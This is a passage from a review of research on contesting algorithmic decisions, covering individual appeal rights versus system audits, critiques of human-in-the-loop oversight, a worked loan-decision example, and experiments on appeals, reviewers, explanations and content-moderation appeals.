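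Exit can weaken voice, though. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality would leave first, and that their complaints would be lost. If the most confident applicants all opt out of a bank's algorithm, those who remain may be less likely to challenge it. It is also unclear whether people value appeals and opt-outs more when a human is involved in the original decision. Wang and colleagues expected that they would, because the human could act on what they said, but acknowledged that people might instead value both more as substitutes for a missing human.

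### Rights for individuals and controls on systems

Lawmakers can give each person a right to challenge a decision, or they can regulate the system that makes the decisions. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) reports that American proposals have mostly favoured controls on the whole system before it is used. The paper argues for an individual right to contest as well, modelled on due process, the legal tradition that people facing serious decisions should have a fair chance to challenge them.

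The paid debt in Kim's file shows why an individual right might be necessary. An auditor could test the bank's model on 100,000 past loans, find it accurate and even-handed, and still miss the mistake that Kim already knows about. Some errors are visible only to the person they affect, and a system-wide control gives that person no way to report them.

Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest by whether the law sets precise rules or looser standards, and by whether it concentrates on procedure or also creates substantive rights. For example, a law could require Kim's bank to reply within 30 days, which is a rule, or "promptly", which is a standard. It could require the bank only to consider Kim's objection, or also to reverse a refusal if the file contains a material error. A purely procedural right gives Kim a hearing but leaves the bank free to reject any argument. Metikoš and van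 Domselaar report that Kaminski and Urban also consider contestation without an explanation a "meaningless endeavor".

Audits and impact assessments can protect people who never complain. An impact assessment, which examines a system's likely effects before an organisation uses it, can prevent a refusal that an appeal could at best reverse months later. Audits can also find patterns that no individual could see. If a bank refuses women twice as often as men with the same finances, a woman can't tell from her own refusal letter, and every file may be accurate. Repairing the model would help all the women affected, including those without the time or confidence to appeal.

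However, these controls let other people decide what counts as a problem. If the bank hires an auditor to compare approval rates by sex, the auditor will not discover that the model penalises people who move house often.

*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes a middle way, giving affected groups rights to contest AI systems. A tenants' association could perhaps challenge the software local landlords use without first finding a tenant willing to bring a case alone. That would suit people who object to the system itself, though the association's priorities won't always match those of a tenant whose application failed.

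Individual rights and system-wide controls can also support each other. An auditor would know where to look after fifty successful appeals about the same outdated database, and a published audit would give the next appellant some evidence. This depends on someone recording why appeals succeed.

### The argument against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed that humans must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green has two objections to all of them.

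The first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask. Green cites experiments and field studies in which people followed bad recommendations and overrode good ones. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. Green extends the objection to human review requested after a decision, which also puts the burden on people who may lack the means or knowledge to ask.

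The second objection is that requiring oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, so long as the judges kept their discretion over sentences. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence, and the worries about its accuracy and fairness remain if it may. Green argues that an agency should improve or abandon an algorithm that needs frequent overrides.

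Human oversight also affects who gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. Newspaper headlines blamed human error for the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank, and the gauge they relied on misled them. Managers had also tolerated a recurring fault in the pipes for weeks.

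Green gives an example in which the person harmed was a decision subject. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers may have deserved punishment, but punishing them did not protect the next person the system misidentified.

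Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, the blame went to the manufacturer rather than the technicians. The technicians could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning, and the cause emerged slowly. A wrongly refused loan is neither sudden nor public, so in Kim's case it is more likely that nobody is blamed.

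One reply to Green's first objection, and an important one for agency, is that reviewers don't need to predict better than the algorithm in general if they have information it lacks. A loan officer with mediocre judgement can still read a receipt showing that Kim has paid off a debt. Green responds to a version of this point by citing evidence that people give too much weight to the factors an algorithm highlights, even when they have other information. That is a serious problem when a judge has to balance a risk score against a defendant's family circumstances, but it seems less serious when the new information is a document that settles the matter. If so, reviewers should be most useful when decision subjects can send them evidence, which few human-in-the-loop requirements provide for.

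Green also accepts that better design might help, such as having reviewers record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, or justify each override in writing. But Green argues that even perfect reviewers would leave some injustices in place. If they stopped a facial recognition system from causing wrongful arrests, for example, the police could then use it to watch people more efficiently, and critics could find it harder to object.

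That argument would count against any safeguard that works, including an appeal, an audit or a board, because each makes the system around it easier to defend. Showing that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad algorithms would also require knowing what the agencies would have done without the rules. In *Loomis*, a court reasoned the way Green fears, but one case cannot show how often this happens.

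Green's own remedy is institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use without the council's approval. This procedure is stronger than most oversight boards in one respect, because the council can refuse a technology before it harms anyone. It gives residents a collective say, but someone with a complaint about one decision would still need an appeal.

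### A worked illustration

As an invented example, suppose a bank's algorithm makes 10,000 loan decisions and gets 1,000 wrong, each time by refusing someone who should have had a loan.

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks 10,000 decisions, 1,000 of which are wrong. If the reviewer corrects 30% of the errors but also reverses 2% of the correct decisions, the review fixes 300 decisions and introduces 180 new errors, for a net gain of 120 correct decisions.

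If the 1,000 wronged people can appeal instead, half of them know that they can, and a fifth of those do, so 100 people appeal. Of these, 60 win. The bank carries out 65% of the rulings, so 39 people get their loans. Together the four rates leave 961 errors in place, though none of them is absurdly low.

The reviewer seems to do better, but small changes can reverse the ranking.

| What changes | Reviewer: fixed minus spoiled | Appeal: fixed |
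|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 − 180 = 120 | 39 |
| The reviewer catches 20% of errors | 200 − 180 = 20 | 39 |
| The reviewer wrongly reverses 3% of correct decisions | 300 − 270 = 30 | 39 |
| The algorithm makes 500 errors | 150 − 190 = −40 | About 20 |
| The algorithm makes 3,000 errors | 900 − 140 = 760 | 117 |
| Everyone wronged knows of the appeal and half of them use it | 300 − 180 = 120 | 195 |

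The reviewer's net gain depends heavily on how accurate the algorithm is. If the algorithm makes e errors in 10,000 decisions, the reviewer's net gain is 0.3e − 0.02(10,000 − e), or 0.32e − 200, while the appeal fixes 0.039e. The appeal does better when there are fewer than about 712 errors, and below 625 the reviewer spoils more decisions than they fix. A more accurate algorithm leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil, so a bank that improved its algorithm could find that the same conscientious reviewer now did more harm than good.

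Low use limits the appeal most, because only a fifth of the people who know about it use it. Telling all 1,000 people about it would raise the total only to 78. If nothing else changed, about 62% of those who know about the appeal would have to use it to match the reviewer's 120.

The comparison favors appeals because it assumes that nobody wins who should have lost. It may also overstate the harm the reviewer does to applicants, because some of the 180 spoiled decisions would be loans to people who should have been refused, and those mistakes mostly cost the bank, at least at first.

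Suppose a board examines ten cases. If it rules only on those ten, it can fix at most ten errors. But one of them might expose a faulty rule that caused 400 of the 1,000. If the bank changes the rule and reopens the old files, the board has fixed 400 decisions, more than either the reviewer or the appeal. If the bank changes the rule only for the future, nearly all of the people it has already refused get nothing, though the next 10,000 applicants will face about 400 fewer errors. The board also has to find the faulty rule. If it has a one in ten chance of finding it and the bank always reopens the files, the board fixes an average of 40 decisions, about the same as the appeal. The chance has to exceed 30% for the board to fix more than the reviewer on average.

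All these figures count corrected decisions, so they measure accuracy. The appeal gives 39 people effective control, while the reviewer gives it to no one, because the 300 people took no part in the corrections. The board also gives it to no one, unless a borrower's complaint led it to the faulty rule. The bank could change the reviewer's result by asking people for missing facts before refusing them. If their answers led to even 100 of the 300 corrections, the reviewer would give more people effective control than the appeal does.

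## Experiments on decision subjects: does a human, an appeal or an audit matter?

Experimenters can randomly assign people to read descriptions of the same decision that either include or omit an appeal, then compare their answers. Any difference beyond chance comes from the appeal. Researchers have tested appeals, human decision-makers, explanations and audits this way, measuring which system people would choose, how much control they feel they have and how fair they find the process. They have not measured effective control, because nobody in these experiments had a real decision to change.

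### Choosing between hiring systems

Wang and colleagues recruited 1,919 American job seekers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. About three quarters said that an AI had evaluated them before. Each respondent saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which one in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they came with an explanation, an opt-out, an appeal to a human or an independent bias audit.

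This method is called a conjoint experiment. If researchers asked job seekers whether they would like an appeal, nearly everyone would presumably say yes, but choosing between two whole systems often forces them to give something up. In one pair, the AI in System A decided alone, gave no explanation and wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants. In System B, a human decided after seeing the AI's suggestion and applicants got an explanation, but the error rate was 30%.

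The usual measure of a feature's importance is its average marginal component effect. Let Y be 1 if a respondent chooses a system and 0 if not, and let A be 1 if the system offers an appeal and 0 if not. The effect of the appeal is E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0], averaged over all combinations of the other features. Respondents chose 57.9% of the systems with an appeal and 42.3% of those without one, so the effect is 15.6 percentage points. Because the computer drew the features independently, the systems with an appeal were on average no better or worse in other ways.

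| Feature | Effect on the chance of being chosen | Change in that effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides | +0.287 | −0.046 (−0.067 to −0.025), both human options combined |
| AI screens first, human decides | +0.257 | As above |
| Appeal | +0.156 | +0.001 (−0.020 to 0.022) |
| Opt-out | +0.129 | +0.005 (−0.016 to 0.026) |
| Explanation | +0.128 | +0.010 (−0.011 to 0.030) |
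| Bias audit | +0.068 | +0.012 (−0.009 to 0.032) |
| Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% | +0.285 | Not applicable |

Having a human make the decision mattered about as much to these job seekers as removing two thirds of the wrongful rejections. The appeal mattered a little more than half as much as the human decision, and the audit about a quarter as much. The audit's low value fits the idea that people want something they can use themselves. Another possible explanation is that applicants who don't expect discrimination have little reason to care about a bias audit.

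An average effect can be positive even when most people dislike the feature. Suppose an appeal makes 40 out of 100 people more likely to choose a system, by 50 percentage points each, and the other 60 less likely, by 10 points each. The average effect is +14 points, though most people would rather do without the appeal. There is some direct evidence of how many people preferred a human. Of the respondents, 77% chose systems with a human more often than systems where the AI decided alone, but that figure is noisy because each person made only eight choices.

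The difference between the two human options is more puzzling. A human who sees only the applicants the AI has passed can't rescue any of the others. People who want a human to catch wrongful rejections should therefore strongly prefer that the AI only make suggestions, and the preference should grow with the error rate. Respondents preferred this version by only 3 percentage points, and in an exploratory analysis Wang and colleagues found that the margin hardly changed with the error rate. People seem to have responded mostly to the idea that a human decides, and much less to what that human could do for them.

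### Why more errors did not make the appeal more attractive

If job seekers valued an appeal only for correcting errors, it should have been worth more to them at an error rate of 30% than at 10%. A non-significant result in an ordinary statistical test can't establish that there was no such increase, because the data may just be too noisy to detect it.

Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of up to 0.05 in a feature's effect would be too small to matter. They then checked whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lay between −0.05 and +0.05. The interval for the appeal ran from −0.020 to 0.022, which would have passed even with a limit of 0.03. The opt-out and the audit passed too.

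Human involvement did not pass the test. If people valued it because humans correct errors, its value should rise with the error rate, but it was 0.285 at an error rate of 10%, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. The decline is not significant in an alternative statistical model, so it is weak evidence that people trust humans less when errors are common.

The result for appeals is far from what error correction would predict, as a rough calculation shows. In this experiment, lowering the error rate by one percentage point raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 0.014. Suppose applicants expect an appeal to reverse half of all wrongful rejections. At an error rate of 10%, it would save 5 in every 100 qualified applicants, which should raise the system's chance of being chosen by about 0.07. At 30%, it would save 15, which should raise that chance by about 0.21. The appeal's effect should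 therefore have grown by 0.14 between the two error rates, more than six times the top of the interval.

The appeal was also worth 0.150 when the error rate was only 10%. By the same arithmetic, an appeal that reversed every wrongful rejection would be worth about 0.14. Wang and colleagues caution that the effects are not exchange rates between features, so these figures shouldn't be taken too literally. Still, error correction alone seems unlikely to account for them.

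This doesn't show that respect accounts for the rest. Respondents were told only that a human re-review was available, not how well it worked. They may have assumed that an employer with a bad algorithm would also run bad appeals, which would cancel out the greater need for appeals. Or they may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate.

Applicants may also want an appeal out of self-interest. They usually don't know whether they are qualified, and an appeal gives them a second chance at the job whether or not the first rejection was a mistake, so its value to them need not depend much on the error rate. Such applicants care about the outcome, as the instrumental account says, but not particularly about correcting errors. The experiment can't distinguish them from applicants who want to be treated with respect.

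The results provide little evidence on whether safeguards strengthen each other. Respondents valued the appeal 2.5 percentage points more when a human was already involved in the decision, but this difference, too, is not statistically significant in the alternative model. They valued the opt-out the same whether or not a human was involved.

### Feeling in control

Perceived control is a closer measure of agency than a choice between systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) measured it among 1,198 people in the UK. Each respondent read three descriptions of how the state might handle tax returns, welfare claims and bail. After each one, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the country was losing control over important government decisions, and that "anonymous forces" made the decisions affecting their lives. The average of the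 two ratings measures perceived loss of control.

The score averaged 4.14 when human officials did the work. It was 0.36 higher, at about 4.50, when the description had an AI doing the work and listed benefits such as faster and more consistent decisions. The same description also raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. People can therefore trust an institution more while feeling they have less control, and measuring only trust would not have revealed that loss.

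Other versions listed the benefits and then added a passage about how hard it was to challenge the AI's decisions. The score for loss of control rose to 5.36, and trust fell below its level with human officials. The 5.36 is best compared with the 4.50 for beneficial AI, since that version listed the benefits without this passage. The passage therefore raised the score by about 0.86.

The passage changed several things at once, so 0.86 should not be treated as the effect of taking away an appeal. In the welfare version, the agency has cut its staff, and the remaining officials approve most of the AI's decisions without a meaningful review. An AI also handles the first appeal, so claimants reach a human only at the next stage, through a complex formal complaint. A respondent might object to any of these. The bail version differs from the welfare version, and makes defendants prove that the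 AI's assessment is wrong.

The wording is also heavily negative. The tax version ends by calling the system a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Two further passages, one about the state's dependence on AI and one about secret criteria, each produced a score of 5.43. The three passages make different criticisms but had nearly the same effect, so respondents may have been reacting to bad news about AI in general. In a pre-test with 301 people, Wuttke and colleagues confirmed that the passage on contestability made respondents less confident that they could effectively challenge unfair treatment by the state. The pre-test shows that people understood the passage, but not that this belief caused the loss of perceived control.

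The study lacks two useful comparisons. An AI system with a good appeal process would show whether an appeal can restore the control that people feel they lose even to a beneficial AI. A human bureaucracy whose decisions are equally hard to challenge is needed to separate people's dislike of being judged by an AI from their dislike of being unable to challenge a decision. The two survey statements are also about the country and life in general, so they measure something broader than a claimant's control over one decision.

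### An appeal for Kim, and an employee who checks

In the Kim experiment, Yurrita and colleagues varied the appeal separately from everything else. They wrote 24 versions of the story, in which Kim wanted the loan for a house or a holiday, did or did not get an explanation, and had either no appeal or one of two kinds of appeal. Half of the versions included the bank employee. Each of the 267 respondents read one version and answered seven questions about the procedure, and the average of their answers was their fairness rating.

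The appeal clearly raised the rating, but the employee did not. Since a small study can miss a real effect, Yurrita and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about seven times as likely if the employee made no difference as if the employee did. The employee slightly lowered the ratings for consistency and lack of bias. Still, 75 of the 267 respondents asked for more human involvement in their written comments, including some whose version already had an employee.

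The questionnaire exaggerates the appeal's effect because one of its seven questions was about whether Kim could get the decision corrected, and people who had just read that Kim could appeal naturally said yes. After accounting for the other features, the appeal explained 46% of the remaining variation in answers to that question, but only 10% for the question about voice. This helps explain why perceived fairness rose clearly even though respondents still gave low ratings to Kim's voice and influence.

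More surprisingly, an explanation did not make the appeal seem fairer, although it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. But the respondents only judged a process that allowed an appeal. Someone who had to write one would probably soon notice if the reasons were missing.

### How much the human does

The employee at Kim's bank stepped in only when the algorithm was unsure. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) compared four arrangements with different amounts of human work. They ran the study at a German research institute but recruited 1,598 Americans on MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants each read about one arrangement in three settings: sending police to areas with a high risk of crime, admitting students to schools and placing refugees in towns where they are likely to find work. They rated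 each procedure's fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7.

| Arrangement | Average fairness | Average expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human always analyses the case, with the algorithm's help | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human decides without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human has the final say but usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm decides and no human can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

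All four scores are above the middle of the scale, and the highest and lowest are only 0.56 points apart. Participants rated a careful human with an algorithm as the fairest arrangement, fairer than a human alone. Their ratings of a human alone and a human who usually went along with the algorithm did not differ significantly.

That last result is worrying for people's agency. Having a human who rarely looks at the case is close to the quasi-automation of the Polish employment service. If the public considers this as fair as an ordinary human decision, an organisation could cut its reviewers' work to almost nothing without much damage to its fairness ratings.

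When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for expected accuracy, the careful human's advantage over the human working alone mostly disappeared, but the dislike of full automation hardly changed. People therefore seem to object to a machine deciding alone for reasons other than its mistakes, which agrees with the hiring experiment. However, the same people rated fairness and accuracy one after the other, so some may have called a procedure accurate because they already thought it fair.

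A later experiment found a much larger effect of human involvement. In 2025, Yurrita and colleagues asked 223 people about a city that uses AI to detect illegal holiday lets. In some versions, the AI decided whether to send the owner a warning. In others, it only flagged the property, and a civil servant evaluated the result and made the decision. Respondents rated the process with the civil servant about 1.25 points fairer on a scale from −3 to 3. They also thought this arrangement was more competent and had more integrity. Its average rating for benevolence was higher too, but still negative, at −0.49 compared with −1.68 without the civil servant.

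### A human signature or a reason

Human involvement might also matter less if the decision letter were better. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this with 4,250 people in Germany, selected to match the population in age, gender and education. Participants read official decisions about an asylum seeker's request to move nearer to his sister, a mother's application for a bilingual daycare place and a student's application for a master's degree. Some letters carried an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was entirely automated.

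The letters also gave different reasons. In the daycare case, the shortest letter only refused the place. A second version added that the decision followed the applicable regulations, and a third described the general criteria. The two most detailed versions gave the criteria and then discussed the mother's own case. One said that the daycare centres she had chosen were full, and the other said that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

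Participants rated the human decisions about 0.42 points fairer on a seven-point scale. The gap was more than 0.47 points when the letter gave no reasons or only general ones. It shrank to 0.17 when the letter gave the cause of the decision in the person's own case, and to 0.21 when it described what would have changed the result. With these two kinds of explanation, the gap nearly vanished for the university application but remained at 0.26 and 0.36, respectively, for the daycare place.

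Reasons therefore mattered more than whether a human made the decision. Henning and Langenbach estimate that an automated decision that explained the cause seemed about 0.64 points fairer than a human decision without reasons. Individual reasons also support agency. The mother can call the centres to check whether they are full, and if one has a free place, she has grounds for a challenge.

The sentence about applicable regulations gives the person affected nothing to check, yet it raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions by about 0.30 points and of human decisions by about 0.39. An office that tested its letters only by asking people how fair they seemed might therefore be satisfied with a sentence that contains no useful information.

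### Why the results on human involvement clash

Human involvement was the most valuable feature in the hiring experiment but made no difference in the Kim experiment. The most likely reason is that the humans had different roles. In the hiring experiment and the study of holiday lets, a human made the final decision with advice from the AI. In the Kim experiment, a bank employee supervised an algorithm that made most of the decisions on its own. Yurrita and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, and note that a 2020 study also found no effect when a human supervised every algorithmic decision. Respondents may reasonably have thought that the algorithm was still making the decisions, even with a human supervising it.

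Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results support this, since fairness ratings depended on how much of the analysis the human did. Moving from full automation to a human who usually relied on the algorithm raised the rating by only 0.20 points, or roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. Yurrita and colleagues had planned their sample to detect effects about four times as large, so Kim's employee may have had an effect too small for their experiment to detect.

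How people are asked probably matters too. The job seekers compared two systems side by side in a table with a row stating who decides, while Kim's respondents read one story and had no other bank to compare. A comparison draws attention to a difference that people might not otherwise think about. Yurrita and colleagues report that Nagtegaal (2021) found a preference involving mixed human and algorithmic decisions on complex tasks only when people saw the options together.

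The forced choice itself seems less important. Wang and colleagues also asked respondents to rate how acceptable each system was, and the features ranked in a similar order, although respondents could see both systems when they gave those ratings. The method can't explain everything, because people in the holiday-let study rated a single version, as Kim's respondents did, and the human made a large difference there.

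The type of decision is a third explanation. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that people considered human decisions less fair in policing than in the other two settings. They also describe Nagtegaal's finding that public employees thought humans were fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithms were fairer for simple ones. A loan decision based on income and credit history may look like a calculation, and some of Kim's respondents praised the process for relying on facts.

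It may also matter that Kim could try another bank, while the owner of a holiday let has to deal with the city. The two studies by Yurrita and colleagues differ in both the human's job and the kind of institution, so comparing them can't show which difference was responsible. An experiment that gave Kim's bank a human who decides, and changed nothing else, would help settle this.

### What people say they want

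In these experiments, people could choose a safeguard such as an appeal without waiting longer for a decision or doing extra paperwork. Real appeals take time and may fail, and some people who want the right to appeal would never use it. Respondents in the hiring experiment also couldn't reject both systems, so it doesn't show how many would refuse to apply to an employer that offered neither a human nor an appeal.

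Their other answers suggest that many would apply anyway. When Wang and colleagues asked whether employers have the right to use AI in hiring, respondents gave an average of 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.24 when they were asked whether they would apply to employers that do. About 8% doubted that right and still intended to apply. A large number of applications doesn't prove that people accept an employer's system, because some applicants may simply need a job.

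Preferences are also a poor guide to which safeguard protects people best. Job seekers valued the audit least, although audits can find biases that no single applicant could see. They valued an appeal more, but the experiment only listed it as "available" in a table, which an employer could truthfully say of an appeal process that upholds every rejection.

None of these experiments included an oversight board. The bias audit is the closest substitute because it also examines a system from outside, but a board may be able to hear a person's complaint and order a new decision. The low value job seekers put on an audit is therefore weak evidence about how they would value a board, especially one they could approach themselves.

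## Experiments on the form of an appeal and on who should judge it

Respondents in the Kim experiment thought a bank that allowed appeals was fairer than one that did not. But they read about the appeal in a short story, and real appeals vary a lot. A person might press a "request review" button, fill in a form or speak to someone by phone. The reviewer might be a contractor, a volunteer, a panel of experts or another algorithm. Much of the research on these differences concerns social media, where software and human moderators remove posts and ban users in very large numbers.

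### Appeals that could not succeed

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on contesting an algorithm's moderation decisions. The experiment compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy people found the decision and how much control they felt they had. None of the forms of appeal improved these ratings.

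This finding is weaker evidence against appeal rights than it seems. According to *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023), the scenarios were hypothetical and nothing the participants wrote could change the unfavourable outcome. The experiment therefore shows how much people value an appeal when they use it and lose.

This makes it a hard test of the idea that people value a hearing for its own sake. If they do, writing an appeal should have improved at least some of the ratings. Earlier research on procedural fairness found that people appreciate a chance to speak even when it comes too late to change the decision. Perhaps typing into a text box doesn't feel much like a hearing. Atreja and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some social media users described appealing as "speaking into a void".

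In their written responses, people defended their behaviour, added context and almost always asked for a human to review the case. Many did not know what to say or how to persuade a moderator. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system, as well as to the decision itself. A reviewer who looks at one post again can do little about these broader objections, even by restoring the post.

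*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) recounts the case of Lance Brown Eyes. Facebook required people to use their real names, and its software systematically suspended Native American users with surnames like his. Many of them appealed, and Brown Eyes got his name back. His appeal gave him effective control over his own account but didn't let him change the rule, and the software went on suspending others. Facebook changed the process only after the community took its complaint to the press.

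### What users designed for themselves

In June 2020, Vaccaro and colleagues held nine online workshops to find out what kind of process people would design. The 33 participants came from three groups that have had trouble with moderation: people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. In each workshop, they discussed a real case. In one case, Francie Latour posted on Facebook about a man who had shouted a racist slur at her two young sons. She quoted the slur, and Facebook deleted her post within 20 minutes.

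Participants first listed the strengths and weaknesses of four kinds of appeal, then invented their own. One of the four was the existing button, which sends a request for review and later emails the result. The others were a structured form that shows what information counts, a forum where users discuss moderation together, and a professional agent who argues the user's case.

Many participants wanted people like themselves to take part in the decisions. Some proposed random juries or votes, and others an elected board that would set standards and hear disputes. They argued that moderators need to know a community to judge what its members say, for example when members reclaim an insult. But they also recognized that a majority vote could silence a minority again, that volunteers might skip their duty or hold extreme views, and that ordinary users would have to look at disturbing material.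 Participants disagreed about whether someone outside a group could ever judge its posts.

Participants also often asked for better communication, including help making their argument and a telephone or video call with a moderator. One suggested that both sides should produce evidence. An artist could show that her work had inspired people, and the platform could show whom the work had offended. Others thought that talking to moderators was pointless because moderators only follow guidelines. One participant designed a magical mug that would carry users' complaints into the mugs of Instagram's board members, who would have to discuss the complaints at their next meeting.

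The most common theme was that platforms should show more compassion. This fits the relational account of fairness, in which people care about how an authority regards them. It is also the easiest request for a company to appear to meet, since it can send a kinder message without changing any decision.

The workshops can't show how common such wishes are, because the participants were small groups of volunteers who had just read about harmful moderation. Nobody built the designs, either. But the workshops do suggest why the appeals in the 2020 experiment might have disappointed people. A text box offers neither contact with a moderator nor a say over the rules, two of the things participants asked for most.

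### Experts, contractors, algorithms and juries

People who ask for a human reviewer may think a human is easier to win over. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) propose that people subject to a decision want control over the process because it improves their chance of a favourable outcome. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human over algorithmic reviewers. This correlation doesn't prove the explanation, but the explanation fits the hiring experiment, in which job seekers may have valued an appeal simply as a second chance at the job.

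*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds of human judge alongside an algorithm. The researchers showed 93 American Facebook users four posts each from a set of nine real posts, nearly all chosen because people in an earlier survey disagreed most about removing them. Each post came with an invented decision to remove it or leave it up, attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of Facebook users. Participants answered five questions, such as whether the process was trustworthy and whether Facebook should keep using it. Together the answers gave a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

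| Who decided | Legitimacy score compared with the algorithm | Named most trustworthy | Named most impartial | Named least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | +1.81 | 41% | 28% | 8% |
| Paid contractor | +0.78 | 14% | 9% | 46% |
| Jury of users | +0.13 | 28% | 18% | 36% |
| Algorithm | 0 | 30% | 51% | 13% |

The expert panel scored significantly higher than the algorithm and the jury, but its 1.02-point lead over contractors was not statistically significant. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the study, *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation* (2022), lists contractors among the processes that experts beat, which the test does not support.

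Pan and colleagues had expected the jury to do best because it is independent of the platform and democratic. But 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% that nobody would vet them properly. Participants did notice the difference in independence, as 25% thought that contractors would carry out the platform's agenda, while only 2% had a similar worry about experts or jurors. But they rarely gave independence as a reason for preferring a process, and only 8% of those who named the expert panel as most impartial did so. They more often mentioned training, and 42% of all participants said in some form that groups are more trustworthy or impartial than single moderators. Half of the participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial, yet a third thought it was the least trustworthy. Many of its critics said that software can't understand context, which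 an impartial judge also needs to do.

Whether people liked the decision mattered more than any of this. Participants had rated, on a five-point scale, how closely the outcome matched what they wanted for the post. Each step up added about 1.87 points to the legitimacy score, roughly as much as replacing an algorithm with a panel of experts. Moving from one end of the scale to the other added about 7.4 points, four times the effect of switching to the panel.

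A respected judge would be most useful if people accepted its decisions even when they disagreed with them. Pan and colleagues found no sign of this, because disagreement lowered the score by about the same amount regardless of who made the decision. With 93 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. The participants were also judging what happened to other people's posts. People whose own posts were removed might care even more about the outcome, or more about getting a hearing.

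The panel is the closest thing in these experiments to an oversight board, and the researchers had bodies like Meta's Oversight Board in mind. But their panel ruled on the post the participant was looking at. A board that hears very few cases might seem less legitimate to the many people whose cases it doesn't hear.

### Does it matter what the human works with?

If a human makes the final decision, people might also care about the software and data behind it. In their work on illegal holiday lets, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes. The interviewees' opinions of the decision-maker seemed to depend on whether a civil servant took part, whether the system followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities, and whether it used public or non-public data.

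They then varied all three in the experiment with 223 people, and only the civil servant made a clear difference. The type of model and the source of the data had no overall effect on whether people thought the decision-maker had integrity, though an exploratory analysis suggested that particular combinations might matter. This is a good reason not to rely on interviews alone, since people can talk sensibly about a feature when asked about it and then hardly react to it when reading a whole scenario.

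The civil servant seems to have made the process look fairer because people thought the arrangement had more competence and integrity. Perceived benevolence did not explain the effect, which is a little surprising because compassion was the favourite theme in the workshops. However, these ratings all came from the same questionnaire, so people may have credited the decision-maker with competence because they already thought the process was fair. Participants' opinion of the city's policy on holiday lets also seemed to affect their fairness ratings, much as agreement with the outcome did in the Facebook study.

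### What five minutes of extra work did

All the studies described so far measured opinions about imaginary cases, but Atreja and colleagues changed the appeal process on a live forum. They used r/pics, a picture-sharing forum on Reddit with more than 29 million members. Volunteers moderate it with the help of automated tools and can ban people permanently, but Reddit requires them to let banned users appeal.

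An appeal normally takes a banned user very little effort. Whatever they first write in reply to the ban message counts as one, even if it is a single sentence. The moderators then have to read through the person's past posts and ask questions, and some users abuse them for their trouble. AppealMod is a program that moves part of this work to the user. It replies with a link to a web form, on which the user has to:

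- copy out the reason for the ban and describe the broken rule in their own words
- describe what they did and why, and whether they would act differently in future
- pick out which of five sample comments the forum should allow

Moderators do not see the appeal until the user has finished. From April to August 2022, the researchers gave the form to about half of the people who appealed, chosen at random, and left the rest with the ordinary process. They did not tell the users about the experiment.

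| | Ordinary appeal | Appeal with the form |
|---|---|---|
| People who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that reached a moderator | 438 (100%) | 131 (30%) |
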